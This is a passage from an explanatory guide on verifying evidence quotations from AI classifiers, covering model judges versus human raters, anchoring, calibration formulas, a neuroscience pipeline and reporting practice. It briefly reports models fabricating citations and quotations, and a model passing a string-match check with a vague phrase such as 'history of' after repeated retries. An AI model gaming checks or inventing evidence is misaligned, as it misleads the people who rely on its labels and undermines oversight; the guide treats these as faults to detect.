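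The best extractor tested, o4-mini, still needed checking. People judged that about 95% of its extractions had good evidence, but it extracted an average of nine items per document, so about one item for every two documents lacked good evidence.

### Can a model judge replace people?

The largest comparison of human and model judgements of support comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-technology evaluations run with the American standards institute NIST. In the 2024 round, people who judged from scratch matched GPT-4o's labels 56% of the time. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that GPT-4o gave a higher grade than the person in 30.8% of cases and a lower one in 13.2%. The published percentages give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.33.

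GPT-4o may have been right in some of these cases. Another person reassessed 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time, but with the original human judge only about a third of the time. The researchers conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people, but a single extra judge can't establish that. The results also suggest that many of the human labels were careless.

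Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. Llama 3.1 also reassessed the disagreements. Where people had judged from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original human judges. Two models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so a second model judge can't replace a human check on the first.

More recent studies report much better agreement with people:

| Study | What the model judged | Cohen's kappa with people |
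|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether quotations support clinical claims | 0.81 and 0.86 |
| *Verified Misguidance* (2026) | Five features of citations from AI search tools | 0.79–0.88 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) | Whether Chinese legal citations exist, are accurate and apply | 0.82 |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) | Various medical tasks in ten studies | 0.59–0.88, median 0.78 |

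Better models can't be the whole explanation, because *Verified Misguidance* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, a smaller model from the same family as the one used at TREC. The study compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements with the majority vote of three annotators, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while TREC used one person's judgement. TREC's judges also had to search passages of 500–1,000 characters for support and sometimes missed it, which is less likely with a short quotation.

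Model judges still have biases, with some more lenient than people and others stricter. In *NormasTCU* (2026), which rated search results in Brazilian Portuguese, every model labelled fewer results irrelevant than any human annotator did, and GPT-5-mini was among the most lenient. Zhang and colleagues' judge and the judge of bibliographic entries were both slightly stricter than people.

A judge can also be good enough to compare classifiers but not to decide individual cases. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. When the researchers ranked every combination of system and question, tau fell to between 0.47 and 0.54. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a newer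 judge, GPT-OSS 120B. It closely reproduced the human ranking of whole systems, but its scores on individual questions varied more.

The difference arises because many individual errors cancel out in an average. A hospital could therefore use a model judge to choose between two prompts, but should be more cautious about using it to discard the evidence for one patient's label.

### Anchoring

People are less useful as a check on a model if they see its answer first, because they tend to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

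In the New York excerpts, 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested were chosen by a majority of unaided workers. Among workers who saw the suggestions, the share rose to 81% to 87%, depending on how the software displayed them. One label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 uses to 19 in 200 excerpts.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels made without the suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen them. Workers were slower with the suggestions, averaging 66–79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the increase.

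The effect may be smaller for experts or for clearer questions, because the workers were not specialists and their labels were subjective enough that even unaided workers often disagreed. Still, a reviewer who approves a model's verdict on a quotation may add little independent evidence.

The remedy is to collect the human judgement first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators inferred facts about speakers and saw the model's answer only after making their own initial judgement. The model's answer could still help them notice things they had missed, such as an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model cited as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian.

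### Calibrating a judge on human labels

A team can correct for a model judge's errors if it knows how often the judge makes each kind. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good items that the judge accepts. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad items that it rejects. If *θ* is the true share of good items, the judge will on average accept this share:

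*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

The first term counts the good items that the judge accepts, and the second counts the bad ones it lets through. Solving for *θ* gives the corrected rate:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it judged the quotations from three classifiers, the results would be:

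| Quotations that really support their labels | Quotations that the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 40% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

The judge overestimates the worst classifier's rate and underestimates the best one's, so a true gap of 55 percentage points between them appears as 33. In the middle row, its two kinds of error cancel out. Of the 960 matches in the worked example, it would reject 72 of the 720 that support their labels and accept 72 of the 240 that do not. The overall rate would be correct even though 144 individual verdicts would be wrong.

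To estimate the two error rates, people and the judge have to assess some of the same quotations independently, and the 200 matches that people have already read are enough for this. But with this judge, the correction is hardly worth making. By Lee and colleagues' formula, running the judge on all 960 matches and correcting the result gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 6 from the human sample alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, slightly smaller than the human sample's.

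Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing the calibration examples in stages. A team labels about ten good and ten bad examples, then spends more of its remaining effort on whichever kind the judge gets wrong more often. The corrected rate stays accurate even if the new material has a different mix of good and bad quotations, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

Those rates may differ between labels. A judge might assess quotations for *former smoker* accurately but regularly accept "chest pain" as evidence that a patient had chest pain when the patient denied it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes another way to calibrate judges, warns that calibration may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. A team should therefore include every important label in the sample that people judge.

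Calibration can also reveal a badly written definition. In the study of bibliographic entries, the judge agreed with a person on 80.4% of 521 fields, with a kappa of 0.67. Many disagreements were about publication type, where the person counted related types as a partial match and the judge counted them as wrong. Kappa rose to 0.77 without that field, and to 0.84 when the field for DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, was also left out. A clearer instruction to the judge might fix such a problem better than a statistical correction.

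### A neuroscience pipeline that uses both checks

In *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, Spencer (2026) combined case-insensitive matching with human review. The system first found 19 psychological themes, such as crew cohesion and boredom, in 2,521 logs from a simulated Mars base in Utah. It then collected research abstracts on each theme. Claude Opus 4.7 rated each abstract as giving direct, indirect or no evidence on four questions, such as whether anyone had found a matching pattern of brain activity.

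A program checked whether each paper Claude cited was among those Claude had received. It searched the list for the cited title, ignoring case and punctuation, and if that failed, it accepted any title with a similarity score above 0.85. It flagged 3.6% of the citations. Spencer treats these as fabricated, although some may have been real titles that Claude had shortened or altered.

This check compared titles, not quotations, but it had the same limitation as any string search. Spencer notes that it can't detect a real paper whose findings Claude misrepresented. Two people therefore rated a sample of 200 abstracts without seeing Claude's ratings. They agreed closely with each other (kappa between 0.82 and 0.95 on the four questions). Claude's agreement with them was only 0.56 at first, but it rose to 0.74 after Spencer repeatedly revised the prompt.

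More than 96% of the citations passed the title check while Claude's ratings of the evidence still differed substantially from people's. The final agreement of 0.74 may also be a little high if it was measured on the same abstracts that guided the revisions, because a prompt can fit the quirks of one sample. Measuring the final agreement on a fresh sample is safer.

Before Claude rated anything, simple word filters removed thousands of abstracts that seemed irrelevant. Spencer also had two people read 100 of these, and they found that the filters had been right about 99% of them. Where the system had found no supporting research, a reviewer repeated the database search by hand and confirmed that there was very little.

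### What to do when a check fails

A program can respond to a failed check by asking the model to try again, withholding the label or sending the case to a person. Retrying takes little effort and can work well when the evidence exists. A second search found full support for most of Claude Opus 5's incomplete clinical quotations. But if the label is wrong, asking for another quotation may just produce one that makes the label look more convincing. The retry prompt should therefore let the model change the label or answer that it found no evidence. Limiting the number of attempts also helps, since a model that keeps trying may eventually pass the check with a short phrase such as "history of".

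Withholding the label lowers coverage, the share of cases with a usable answer. It can also discard correct labels, as happened when the judges rejected many of Gemini's correct answers about cancer trials. Sending cases to people preserves more labels but takes time.

The trade-off is clearest for the 1,000 quotations and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The figures assume that people make no mistakes.

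| Policy | Quotations people read | Labels kept | Kept labels with bad evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every match | 0 | 960 | 240 (25%) |
| Keep only matches that the judge accepts | 0 | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| Also have people read the matches that the judge rejects | 240 | 792 | 72 (9%) |
| Also have people read the 40 quotations that failed the search | 280 | 817 | 72 (9%) |
| Have people read everything | 1,000 | 745 | 0 |

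A person who reads 250 quotations an hour would need a little over an hour to read 280 and four hours to read all 1,000. Reading the 40 failed quotations is the best use of time in this example, because it recovers 25 labels in about ten minutes, while reading the judge's 240 rejections recovers 72 in about an hour.

Reading only the rejections would miss the 72 bad quotations that the judge accepted, so people would have to read some of the accepted quotations as well. For a low-stakes use such as sorting news articles, a random sample may be enough to track the error rate. If a wrong label could affect someone's treatment, a person should read the evidence for every label that matters.

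### What to report

A report on a classifier's quotations should first state the matching rule, including which text the program searched and every difference it ignored. It should then give the share of quotations that matched and, of those, the share that supported their labels, with the counts behind each percentage. If the classifier sometimes abstained or gave no quotation, the report should state whether the totals include those cases.

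Readers need to know how many quotations people judged, how the team chose them, and whether the raters saw the surrounding text or a model's verdict. The team should report agreement between raters both as a percentage and as kappa, because either alone can mislead. If a model supplied any verdicts, the team should name it and report its error rates against human labels.

The report should also account for the rejected quotations, because dropping them makes a classifier look better than it is. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which tests explanations of predictions about clinical trials, does this well by scoring an explanation as empty when the program can find none of its quotations, and keeping that explanation in every statistic.

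For the worked example, with made-up figures for the raters' agreement, a complete report could be as short as this:

The classifier returned 1,000 quotations, one for each label. We searched for each in the patient's own note, ignoring case and differences in spacing, and found 960 (96%). Two nurses, who saw the whole note but no model verdicts, independently judged a random sample of 200 matches. They agreed on 172 (86%, kappa 0.63), and a third nurse decided the rest. Of the 200, 150 supported their labels (75%, 95% interval 69–81%), so we estimate that 72% of all quotations were genuine and supporting. One nurse read the 40 unmatched quotations and found that the model had invented 15 and harmlessly altered 25. We counted all 40 as failures when calculating the 72% estimate.
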